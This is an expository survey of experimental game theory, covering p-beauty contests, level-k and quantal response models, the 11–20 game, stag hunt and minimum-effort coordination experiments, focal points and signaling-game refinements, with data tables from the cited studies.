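In *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) had people play ten rounds in groups of three or seven. In some games the guesses ran from 100 to 200 and p was 1.1 or 1.3, so the process of ruling out numbers ends after a fixed number of steps. With p = 1.3, the first step rules out guesses below 130, the second those below 169, and the third those below 200. First guesses were far from equilibrium here too. Groups of seven came closer to it than groups of three. People who had already played a different beauty contest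 started no closer to equilibrium, but they approached it faster.

Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, changed the target from half the average to half the median or half the maximum. The equilibrium is still 0, but one very high guess barely moves the median and determines the maximum. First guesses in the median game resembled those in the average game, while those in the maximum game were significantly higher.

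The maximum game also shows how much the number of steps counted depends on the assumed starting point. If players start from 50, few appear to have taken one or two steps. If they start from 100, the distribution of steps looks much like those in the other two games. Duffy and Nagel prefer 100, partly because it is the top of the range and partly because it makes the three distributions agree. The second reason relies on the assumption that depth of reasoning does not change with the rules, which a researcher might want to test.

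In 1997 three publications ran the game for their readers with p = 2/3 and much larger prizes. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class return flights from London to New York or Chicago, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* about $800, and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* about $600. Readers had one or two weeks to think and could discuss the problem with anyone.

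| | Entries | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), the source of these data, found that the most popular numbers in all three contests were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. The title refers to the gap between these numbers. Readers took one, two or perhaps three steps, or else saw that the process never ends and chose the equilibrium. No reader's written comments described stopping after exactly four steps.

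Twenty-one entrants to the *Spektrum* contest reported testing the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of these entrants guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One ran the contest on the internet with 150 people, found a winning number of 14.81 and submitted 14.2, narrowly missing the prize. These guesses look like three steps of reasoning, but the entrants based them on how other people had played.

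Nagel and colleagues then fitted a mixture model to these contests and 14 smaller experiments. The model has one bell-shaped cluster of guesses for each level, one for guesses near 0, and an even spread over the whole range for all other guesses. They estimated the centers of the level-1, level-2 and level-3 clusters from the data. In the newspaper data, these were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the theoretical 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The table gives the estimated percentage of people in each cluster.

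| | People | Even spread | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Students in class | 138 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Students at home, with a week to think | 119 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
| Mainly game theorists and economists | 146 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 |
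| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |

The clusters' locations are much more stable than their sizes, so no single distribution of levels describes people in general. Estimates from the smaller groups are rough. The "near 0" column overstates how many people chose the equilibrium, because the researchers fixed that cluster at an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 5, so it includes guesses such as 5 or 8. In the newspaper contests, about 13% of readers chose the equilibrium itself, about half of the 27% in the table.

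People who find the equilibrium may still guess above 0. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the endless chain of reasoning that leads to 0. Of these readers, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 deliberately guessed higher, mostly below 10, but the winning number was 14.7. They knew others would stop reasoning early but underestimated how early.

### With two players, zero cannot lose

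This excuse does not apply in a version with two players. If the players guess a and b, the average is (a + b)/2 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is (a + b)/3. The target is always below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess is closer and wins. A guess of 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other player does, and a player can see this without predicting the opponent's guess.

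Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, gave this game to 132 first-year students in Barcelona as their first beauty contest. In the first round, 13 of them guessed 0 and 28 guessed above 50. Their first guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who began with the ordinary game in groups of 18. Economists at conferences had also guessed well above 0 in an earlier two-player experiment.

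This result is a problem for the level-k account of the game. A level-1 player in the two-person contest should guess 0, because 0 is a best response to any guess, including a random one. Students who guessed 33 apparently took two thirds of the number they expected from the other player and forgot that their own guess was half of the average, so their steps of reasoning were not best responses.

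### Do people reason more deeply with practice?

Guesses fall quickly when the same group plays again. From one round to the next, Nagel's players lowered their guesses in 135 of 144 cases with p = 1/2 and in 163 of 201 cases with p = 2/3. With p = 4/3, guesses rose, and by the fourth round 68% of players chose 100, an equilibrium of that game.

Players learn the average after each round, so their guesses could fall because they take more steps or because they take the same number of steps from a lower starting point. One of Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3 shows how much the starting point matters. The number of steps is the n for which the median guess equals the starting point times (2/3)ⁿ.

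| Round | Average guess | Median guess | Steps from 50 | Steps from the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7 | 35 | 0.9 | – |
| 2 | 20.2 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

The median player went from one step to seven in four rounds if steps are counted from 50, but took two, two and then three steps if they are counted from the previous round's average. If everyone started from 50 and then took exactly two steps from the previous average each round, the guesses would be 22.2, 9.9, 4.4 and 2.0. Guesses can therefore fall towards 0 even if nobody reasons more steps ahead.

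Nagel classified all later guesses in this way and found that two steps from the previous average was the most common depth in every round, pooling the sessions for each p. She concluded that the data gave no support to the idea of increasing depth. Her figures for p = 2/3, in percent, leave some room for disagreement:

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the previous average | 13 | 11 | 6 |
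| No steps | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| One step | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Two steps | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| Three steps | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| More than three | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The share of players at two steps or more rose from 51% to 81%. In the sessions with p = 1/2, it rose from 60% to 77% and then fell to 73%. The most common depth stayed the same, while players below it caught up. Gill and Rosokha, in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite several experiments that found a shift towards higher levels with experience, including Duffy and Nagel's. Most of the decline in guesses comes from the falling starting point, and some of the rest comes from a modest rise in depth.

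Nagel proposed an explanation, learning direction theory, that requires no theory of other people's reasoning. Suppose the average in one round is 40 and a player guesses 30 in the next. Dividing the guess by the earlier average gives a factor of 0.75. If the new average is 27, the target is 18, and a factor of 0.45 would have been better. The theory predicts that this player will now choose a factor below 0.75 and so guess less than 20.25, which is 0.75 times 27. Leaving out players who had just won, 73% of changes in the factor went in the predicted direction. Predicting that everyone lowers the factor would have been right 58% of the time.

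Grosskopf and Nagel tested the role of feedback by having fixed pairs play the two-person contest ten times. When players saw their partner's number after each round, 25 of 34 guessed 0 in the last round. When they learned only whether they had won, 12 of 46 did, and when they learned nothing, 13 of 52 did. Without feedback, guesses did not trend downward. Students seem to have learned to guess low by seeing lower numbers win, and few worked out for themselves why 0 cannot lose. Those who first played the group game, where guesses fell, raised their guesses when they moved to the two-person game. Repetition alone may still lower guesses, since Roberto Weber found in 2003 that guesses in a group contest fell over rounds even without feedback.

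In two of Nagel's three sessions with p = 1/2, the average rose in the last round while the median kept falling. In one, the median fell from 3.3 to 0.57, but the average rose from 3.8 to 13.0 because a few players, perhaps out of frustration, chose very high numbers. Duffy and Nagel designed their median game to reduce the influence of such guesses, and by the fourth round guesses below 10 were more common in it than in the maximum game.

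### Could noise produce the same pattern?

In *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests* (2012), Yves Breitmoser re-examined the evidence and showed that exact best responses do not produce the sequence 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, even with more than two players. The prize goes to the closest guess, so a player should maximize the chance of being closest, which is different from guessing the expected target.

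Suppose two of three players guess at random and p = 2/3. If the third guesses 100g, where g is at most 0.4, the probability of winning is 0.2 + 4g − 7.75g². A guess of 33.3 wins 67% of the time, and the best guess, 25.8, wins 72% of the time. The best guess is below 33.3 because the player's own low guess pulls down the average, and because rivals are most likely to win when they guess low, which is also when the target is low.

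The level-2 guess is even less definite. If 15 other players all guess 33.3, the target for a group of 16 is about 22. Any guess between 9.1 and 33.3 is closer to the target than 33.3 is, so it is certain to win. A level-2 player therefore has no reason to prefer 22 to 15 or 30. If people choose 22, it is because they guess the target they expect, which is a sensible rule of thumb, but the level-k definition doesn't require it.

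Breitmoser also argues that a middling guess need not come from two steps of reasoning. In Nagel's sessions the winning number would have been about 13.5 for p = 1/2 and about 25 for p = 2/3. Both lie in the interval for two steps, so a person who correctly expected the others to guess noisily, without thinking in levels, would also count as level-2. When Breitmoser compared several models on six sets of beauty-contest data, mixtures of QRE and noisy introspection fitted significantly better than mixtures of levels. In noisy introspection, players reason about each other's reasoning, with more noise at each further step.

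Noise of this kind spreads guesses smoothly, because numbers close together have similar chances of winning. It can explain why many people guess somewhere in the twenties, but not why they pick 33 much more often than 31 or 35. Such spikes are easiest to see in the newspaper contests, which had thousands of entries. In Nagel and colleagues' model, the level-1 cluster in these contests has a standard deviation of only 0.9. The winning numbers were between 13 and 17, so random error around a best response to the actual crowd would not produce a narrow spike at 33.

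The other clusters are less sharp. The level-2 cluster has a standard deviation of 4.0 and the level-3 cluster 2.9, although the raw data do show a peak at 22. Guesses around 14 are the most ambiguous, because the third step of the chain is close to the numbers that actually won. Some readers who guessed around 14 had measured or estimated what others would do, for example by running their own contests. The evidence that some people reason exactly one step from 50 is therefore stronger than the evidence that some reason exactly three.

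### The 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game, published in 2012, to make steps of reasoning as easy as possible. Players receive the amount they ask for, in shekels, and 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Starting from 20, each step of reasoning lowers the request by one, so level-1, level-2 and level-3 players ask for 19, 18 and 17.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which players randomize over requests from 15 to 20. Every request in that range must earn 20 shekels on average. A player who asks for 19 gives up one shekel for a chance at the 20-shekel bonus, so the opponent must choose 20 with probability 1/20. Asking for 18 gives up two, so the opponent must choose 19 with probability 2/20, and so on down the range. The table compares the percentage choosing each request in this equilibrium, among Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students,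 and in the logit QRE for λ = 0.5 per shekel.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| QRE, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 25 | 24 | 18 | 10 |

Almost three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which corresponds to one to three steps. Few went further, even though each additional step requires only subtracting one. Arad and Rubinstein also tried a version that made 20 a more attractive starting point and another that removed the cost of undercutting. Neither version led people to reason more deeply.

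The QRE has no levels of reasoning, yet it predicts that 67% of requests fall between 17 and 19, and its most common request is the same as the students'. A hump in that region is therefore weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The QRE fits less well below 17. It predicts that 22% of players ask for 15 or 16, but only 7% did. It also predicts that almost nobody asks for less than 15, but 13% of the students did. A model in which players stop after three steps better explains the sudden drop at 16. Neither account explains the requests below 15, which would require level 6 or above. Those students may have misunderstood the game or gambled.

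### Sixteen predictions for each person

A single choice can match a rule by accident, so the guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford are important evidence in this dispute. Of their 88 people, 43 made the exact guess of one rule in at least 7 of 16 games. Payoffs fell gradually with distance from the target instead of going to the closest player, so the best strategy was to aim at the expected target, and Breitmoser's objection to the chain of best responses does not apply. The games also varied in difficulty, taking from 3 to 52 rounds of ruling out guesses to reach the equilibrium.

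Random guessing would rarely hit a level's exact prediction in at least 7 of 16 games. Even if a person's guesses were spread evenly over just 20 whole numbers around the prediction, a narrow band in ranges that span hundreds of numbers, the chance would be about 6 in a million. Of the 43 people, 32 followed level-1 or level-2, so most of this group, too, stopped after one or two steps.

The remaining 45 people are harder to describe. When Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated the most likely rule for all 88 people, they assigned 43 to level-1, 20 to level-2, 3 to level-3, 14 to the equilibrium and 8 to other rules. They also ran a stricter analysis that used the record of what people had looked up on the screen and required each person's rule to pass a check for missing types. This left 29 people at level-1, 14 at level-2, 1 at level-3 and 10 at the equilibrium. One person best responded to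 what the other players actually did, and 33 fitted none of the rules well enough to be assigned one.

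## What do the two models say about coordination games?

A beauty contest with p below 1 has a single Nash equilibrium, so researchers can ask how far from it people's reasoning stops. A coordination game has several equilibria. For example, whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by switching sides alone. Nash equilibrium does not determine which of these outcomes a group will reach. This often matters, because one equilibrium may be better for everyone than another. Level-k and QRE do select an equilibrium, and they often select the same one because both usually start from random play.

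### The stag hunt

The standard example of a coordination game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's discussion of the social contract, published in 1755. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 9, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 5 either way.

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
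| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 5 | 5 |

Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 5/9, which makes the expected payoff from stag, 9 × 5/9, equal to the 5 from hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players earn more in it than in the others. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that a player loses more by deviating from it alone than by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium. A hunter loses 5 by switching from hare to stag when the other stays with hare, but only 4 by switching from stag to hare when the other stays with stag.

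A level-1 hunter expects the partner to choose at random, so stag has an expected payoff of 4.5 and hare is better. A level-2 hunter expects the partner to choose hare and so also chooses hare, as does everyone at higher levels. The cognitive hierarchy model makes the same prediction, because its higher-level players expect a mixture of hunters who choose at random and hunters who choose hare.

In a logit QRE, the probability p of choosing stag satisfies p/(1 − p) = exp(λ(9p − 5)). At λ = 0, p is one half. Stag is slightly worse than hare against a partner who chooses at random, so as λ rises, both hunters lean towards hare, which makes stag worse still. If hare pays 4 instead of 5, a level-1 hunter prefers stag, as do hunters at every higher level, and the QRE curve leads to stag as λ rises.

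| λ | Share choosing stag, hare pays 5 | Share choosing stag, hare pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Both games have the same two equilibria in definite choices, and the hunters in each would be better off if they all hunted stag. Adding a third hunter also changes the prediction. If stag pays 9 only when all three choose it and hare pays 4, stag is worth an average of 9/4 = 2.25 against two partners who choose at random, and both models again predict hare.

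But QRE does not rule out the stag equilibrium. In the game where hare pays 5, two more solutions appear once λ exceeds about 0.63. At λ = 1, hunters choose stag 0.7%, 60% or 98% of the time in the three solutions. The middle solution is unstable. If 55% of a population chooses stag, the logit response is 49%, and play drifts down towards hare. If 65% chooses stag, the response is 70%, and play drifts up. Goeree and colleagues describe the middle solution as the border between these two regions. More players or higher effort costs enlarge the region from which play drifts to the bad equilibrium. QRE can therefore fit a population that nearly always hunts stag, but that solution isn't on the part of the curve that starts from random play.

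### Selection without the logit formula

The path from random play to hare does not depend on the logit formula, which Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected using their data. Suppose only that each hunter chooses the better option more than half the time, as regular QRE requires. A hunter then chooses stag more than half the time only if the partner does so more than 5/9 of the time, and the same is true of the partner. So either both choose stag at most half the time or both choose it more than 5/9 of the time. No continuous path of equilibria can cross that gap, so one that starts at random play cannot reach the stag equilibrium.

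In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) study how far such arguments go. They add three conditions to those of regular QRE: all players with the same number of options respond to payoffs in the same way, only the differences between payoffs matter, and the names of the options have no effect. Individual players can differ, as long as the experimenter draws the players for every role from the same population.

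Their main theorem covers games in which each player has two options. A player's stakes are the difference between the expected payoffs of the two options. A player's extremeness is the probability of the option they choose more often. A set of choice probabilities is a symmetric QRE if and only if it is a regular QRE and the players rank in the same order by stakes and by extremeness.

For example, suppose Ann's better option is worth 2 more than her other one and she chooses it 80% of the time, while Bob's is worth 3 more and he chooses it 70% of the time. Both favor the better option, so this is a regular QRE. It is not a symmetric QRE, because that requires both players to share a response curve that rises with the stakes, and Bob has more at stake but chooses his better option less often. When ranking the players by stakes gives the same order as ranking them by how often they choose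 the better option, such a curve can always be drawn, so the ranking condition is sufficient as well as necessary. In games with two players and two options, the ranking condition alone excludes at least three eighths of all possible outcomes.

Friedman and Mauersberger's extra conditions for symmetric QRE help to select an equilibrium when the players' payoffs differ. If one player will choose an option only when the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it, and the other player's threshold is below 50%, regular QRE can connect random play to all three Nash equilibria. Symmetric QRE connects random play to only one equilibrium in some of these games, but in others it does not narrow the choice to one. Whenever it does select one, that equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning that it has the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. All logit QREs are symmetric, so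 in these cases the logit curve must lead to the same equilibrium.

### Group size and the cost of effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the most influential experiments on this problem. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Every common effort is an equilibrium, whatever the size of the group, because a player who raises effort alone does not raise the minimum, and one who lowers it alone loses more from the lower minimum than they save on effort.

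Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, summarizes what happened:

| Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 10 cents | First choices varied widely; 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| The same groups | Zero | 84% chose effort 7 at once, and 96% by the fifth round |
| The same groups | 10 cents again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
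| Pairs with a new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 10 cents | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

Players switched quickly to 7 when effort was free, which suggests that they understood the game and that the collapse came from uncertainty about each other.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, explain the pattern with noise. In their analysis, c is the cost of a unit of effort as a fraction of what an extra unit of the minimum is worth, and n is the number of players. As noise vanishes, the logit equilibrium goes to the lowest effort if nc is greater than 1 and to the highest if nc is less than 1. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, c was one half or zero, so in the large groups nc was 7 to 8 when effort cost money and 0 when it was free. In pairs with costly effort, nc was exactly 1, on the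 borderline, which fits the lack of a trend when partners changed. Players with a fixed partner have another reason to choose 7, because they can try to influence what the partner does next.

Goeree and Holt tested this account with values of nc below and above 1. Ten students in each session played ten rounds in changing pairs, choosing any effort from 110 to 170 cents. Each received the lower of the two efforts minus c times his or her own. Three sessions used c = 1/4 and three used c = 3/4. Matching the partner's effort is the best response in both cases, but the cost of a mistake differs. When c = 1/4, a cent too much effort costs a quarter of a cent, while a cent too little costs three quarters. When c = 3/4, these costs are reversed.

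With F(e) the share of players choosing less than e, and f(e) the density of players at e, the logit equilibrium satisfies:

f′(e)/f(e) = λ(1 − F(e) − c)

An extra cent of effort always costs c cents, but it raises the minimum only if the partner has chosen more, which has probability 1 − F(e). Efforts become more common as e rises, as long as this probability exceeds c, so the most common effort is where F(e) = 1 − c. When c = 1/4, three quarters of players choose less than the most common effort, and when c = 3/4, one quarter do.

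In the first round, efforts did not differ significantly between the two costs, and the researchers could not reject an even spread over the whole range at either cost. By the fifth round, the average efforts had diverged. Goeree and Holt fitted the equation to the last three rounds and estimated a noise parameter of 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5. The noise parameter is the inverse of λ, so λ is about 0.135 when payoffs are measured in cents, and an option that pays 7.4 cents more is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. They used the same λ to predict play in groups of three, including games in which the median effort replaced the minimum.

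| Game | c | Observed average, last three rounds | QRE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, minimum (used to estimate λ) | 1/4 | 159 | 154 |
| Pairs, minimum (used to estimate λ) | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Threes, minimum | 0.1 | Stuck at about 170 | 154 |
| Threes, minimum | 0.5 | About 129 | 129 |
| Threes, median | 0.1 | 157 | 150 |
| Threes, median | 0.4 | 136 and 138 | 140 |
| Threes, median | 0.6 | 113 | 130 |

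QRE gets the order right and most of the averages roughly right. The two largest errors are in sessions where players moved close to an end of the range and stayed there, with less noise than the estimate implies. An equilibrium model with one λ also can't explain why sessions with the same cost ended with different averages. The three high-cost sessions with pairs averaged 131, 112 and 135.

QRE and level-k fit the final average efforts in pairs about equally well. A level-1 player, who expects a partner to choose evenly between 110 and 170, raises effort until the chance that the partner has chosen more falls to c. That effort is 155 for c = 1/4 and 125 for c = 3/4, and players at all higher levels choose the same. Unlike the QRE predictions, these require no estimation. But level-k is meant to describe first encounters with a game, and cost made no significant difference to effort in the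 first round. Players learned to respond to cost by playing, whereas level-k predicts that they would do so from the start.

### Which model best fits first choices?

In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (2008), Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri compared the models on players' first choices in five of van Huyck and colleagues' games. Three were minimum games, played by large groups with costly effort, large groups with free effort, and changing pairs. In the other two, from a 1991 paper, people played in groups of nine, and payoffs rose with the group's median effort. In one of these, players lost 5 cents times the square of their distance from the median. In the other, anyone who missed the median earned nothing.

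The researchers also asked whether players treat the others as separate people or as a single person. In a group of 15, if the other 14 players choose at random, the chance that all of them choose at least 2 is (6/7)¹⁴, or 12%. Raising effort from 1 to 2 increases the expected payoff only if this chance exceeds one half, so a level-1 player should choose 1. But if the player thinks of the others as a single person choosing at random, that person chooses at least 4 with probability 4/7 and at least 5 with probability 3/7, so the best effort is 4. The most common first choice was 5. Versions of the models in which players treat the others as one person almost always fitted at least as well as the standard versions, which suggests that few people took group size into account at first.

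The table converts the researchers' results for these simplified versions into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the choices people made. A model that assumed people chose at random among the seven efforts would give each choice a probability of 14.3%. The last column shows the highest value any model could reach if it gave everyone in a game the same probabilities.

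| | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Everyone aims for 7, with errors | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups, costly effort | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 20.0% |
| Large groups, free effort | 29.3% | 47.6% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 49.6% |
| Changing pairs | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Median, squared losses | 15.8% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| Median, zero for a miss | 21.9% | 21.1% | 24.8% | 21.1% | 34.2% |

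The researchers compared each pair of models ten times, once for each combination of game and belief about the other players. Level-k beat QRE four times, tied five times and lost once. The cognitive hierarchy model beat it five times, tied twice and lost three times. Noisy introspection did slightly better than QRE, with two wins and eight ties.

The model in which everyone aims for the payoff-dominant equilibrium, with logit errors, did better than level-k in seven of ten comparisons. It also fitted at least as well as models in which people aim for the risk-dominant equilibrium or for the effort with the best worst case. Earlier findings from games with two options favored risk dominance instead. In the large groups with costly effort, the payoff-dominant model did best on the first choices, although most players ended at the lowest effort.

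The margins between the models are all small. In the large groups with costly effort and in the changing pairs, QRE, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy were practically no better than random choice. We can also learn almost nothing about people's levels from these games, because a level-2 player's best response is to match the effort a level-1 player chooses, so every level above 0 makes the same choice. Levels 1 and 2 differ only in their pattern of errors, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues found to be a weak guide.

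They nevertheless find level-k and the cognitive hierarchy more plausible as accounts of how people think. A player who aims for the best equilibrium must first find all the equilibria and then choose among them. A level-1 player uses the same rule in a coordination game as in a guessing game, and any coordination is a by-product. This argument relies on evidence from other games, since the model they consider less realistic fits these data better.

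### Where repeated play ends

Some economists use QRE as a model of learning in which λ rises as players gain experience. The end point of the curve is then the prediction of where play settles. Simon Anderson, Goeree and Holt showed in 2001 that for the minimum games this end point is effort 1 in the large groups with costly effort, 7 when effort is free, and 4 in pairs. The median final choices were 1, 7 and 5, respectively.

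*Limiting LQRE as a Model of Limiting Outcomes* (2008), a companion paper by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, also tests the median games. In the game with squared losses, three of the six groups settled on 4 and three on 5. The LQRE curve ends at 7 if effort can take any value between 1 and 7, but at 4 if only whole numbers are allowed, as in the experiment. In the game that pays zero for a miss, two of three groups settled on 7 and one on 5, while the curve ends at 4. Allowing for the simplified belief about others moves that endpoint to 7, but it also moves the forecast for the large groups with costly effort from 1 to 4, which is badly wrong.

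The deeper difficulty is that play depends on history. In the median games, each group stayed close to its first median. The same dependence appears in experiments where the cost of effort changes over time. At c = 0.5, players choose high effort significantly more often if the cost has just risen to that level than if it has just fallen to it. A model that predicts the same end point for every group with the same payoffs can't explain this.

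### When the data contain no information about λ

Consider a game in which two people each choose heads or tails and each earns 1 if they match. If the share choosing heads is p, heads is worth p and tails is worth 1 − p. In a game with two options, one can recover λ by dividing the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option by that option's payoff advantage:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

When p is one half, this expression is 0/0. Random choice is a QRE at every λ, because a partner who picks at random makes the options equally good. More data would not help estimate λ, since the likelihood is the same for all values of λ.

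Play that is close to uniform is almost as uninformative. If 51% choose heads, the formula gives λ = 2.00, and if 70% do, it gives 2.12, so very different behavior produces nearly the same estimate. This happens because random choice is the only QRE at any λ up to 2, and just above 2 the other solutions move away from one half very quickly. Friedman and Mauersberger state the formula only for players who do not choose uniformly. The problem in Ochs's game was different. Near its Nash equilibrium, small changes in the data pushed the estimate to zero or infinity, whereas here every λ fits a perfectly even split.

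### Focal points and team reasoning

In heads and tails, as in hide-and-seek, a random level-0 leaves all higher levels indifferent, so level-k predicts that people match only by chance. People actually match much more often. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that players look for a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out because of cues everyone recognizes. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* recounts his example of two opposing commanders who must each decide where to halt without communicating. Schelling thought a commander would accept a prominent feature of the landscape as the line, even if this gave the enemy more territory, because each side expects the other to stop there.

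Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested the strength of such cues in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. When both players earned the same from matching on either option, conspicuous labels often led them to coordinate. Even minute differences in payoffs made the labels much less effective. In the most extreme cases, a 2% difference lowered coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

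The level-k model can explain why players might coordinate less often than if they chose at random. Suppose that matching on X pays the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and matching on Y pays the reverse. A level-1 player expects a random partner and chooses the option with the larger payoff, so the first player chooses Y and the second chooses X. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and tries to match that partner's choice, so the first player chooses X and the second chooses Y. Two players at the same level therefore never match. If 70% of players are level-1 and 30% are level-2, pairs match 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random. When the payoffs are equal, level-1 players are indifferent, and the options' labels can determine their choice.

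This version of level-k lets labels matter only when payoffs are exactly equal, which is too strict. In 2017 Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden reported on matching games in which each player had three options and the players' interests conflicted. Some of the results pointed to level-k reasoning and could not be explained by focal points, while for others the reverse was true.

The rival theory, team reasoning, holds that players ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?" Each player looks for the rule that would be best for the pair if both followed it, and then does their part. This explains why people choose the better option when matching on one pays 2 and matching on the other pays 1. However, *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that much of this evidence has a more ordinary explanation. A player who expects their partner to choose at random also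 prefers the option that pays 2.

Team reasoning and level-k predict different choices in other games. Suppose that matching on A or B pays 10, matching on C pays 9, and A and B are otherwise identical. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and B each pay 3.33 on average and C pays 3, so level-k players choose A or B, match half the time and earn 5 on average. Team reasoners see that they can't coordinate on A or B without talking, so they both choose C and earn 9. In the stag hunt where hare pays 5, team reasoners choose stag and level-k players choose hare.

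*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tests team reasoning against a cognitive hierarchy in which players share beliefs about which option others would pick without thinking. Of its two experiments with games that people played once, one strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy, so neither theory alone accounts for how the subjects coordinated.

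## What do signaling and communication games show?

In the games discussed so far, the players choose at the same time and know the same facts. In a signaling game, one player, the sender, has private information, called the sender's type, and moves first. The other, the receiver, sees the sender's move, or message, and responds without knowing the sender's type. For example, a job applicant knows her own ability and chooses a level of education, which an employer then sees.

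A receiver has to infer the sender's type from the message. If some types send a message and others don't, Bayes' rule gives the right inference. If no type sends it, Bayes' rule doesn't apply, and a Nash equilibrium allows any response to it. Strange responses to messages that nobody sends can then sustain strange equilibria. From the 1980s, theorists proposed stricter definitions, called refinements, to rule out such equilibria.

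### Testing the refinements

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested six refinements of Nash equilibrium, each stricter than the last. For each refinement, they designed a game with one equilibrium that satisfies it and another that satisfies only the weaker definitions.

One of these games tests the intuitive criterion, the best known of the refinements. The sender is one of two equally likely types and chooses among three messages. In one equilibrium both types send the second message, and type 1 earns 3 points and type 2 earns 2. Type 1 could earn at most 2 by switching to the first message, while type 2 could earn 3. According to the intuitive criterion, a receiver who sees the first message should therefore conclude that it came from type 2. The receiver's best response to type 2 gives type 2 the 3 points, so type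 2 would switch, and the criterion rules out this equilibrium. In the equilibrium that survives, both types send the first message.

In the games testing the weaker refinements, subjects tended towards the more refined equilibrium. No single decision rule that the researchers tried fitted the senders' choices, but receivers mostly gave Nash equilibrium responses.

### Noise at every decision

In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games with several moves. In an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), the noise is independent at each decision point, as if a separate agent of the player made each choice. In a signaling game, each type of sender is one such agent, and the receiver has one for each message. Write σ(m|t) for the probability that type t sends message m, and ρ(a|m) for the probability that the receiver responds to m with a. In the logit version, three conditions hold together:

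σ(m|t) ∝ exp(λ × type t's expected payoff from m)

μ(t|m) ∝ prior probability of t × σ(m|t)

ρ(a|m) ∝ exp(λ × the receiver's expected payoff from a, given μ)

At any finite λ, every type sends every message with some positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the receiver's beliefs after any message. As λ rises from zero, the solutions follow a path that in almost all games leads to one equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey compared this predicted equilibrium with data from Banks and colleagues and from a 1993 signaling experiment by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt. The prediction matched the main patterns, including some that contradict the intuitive criterion.

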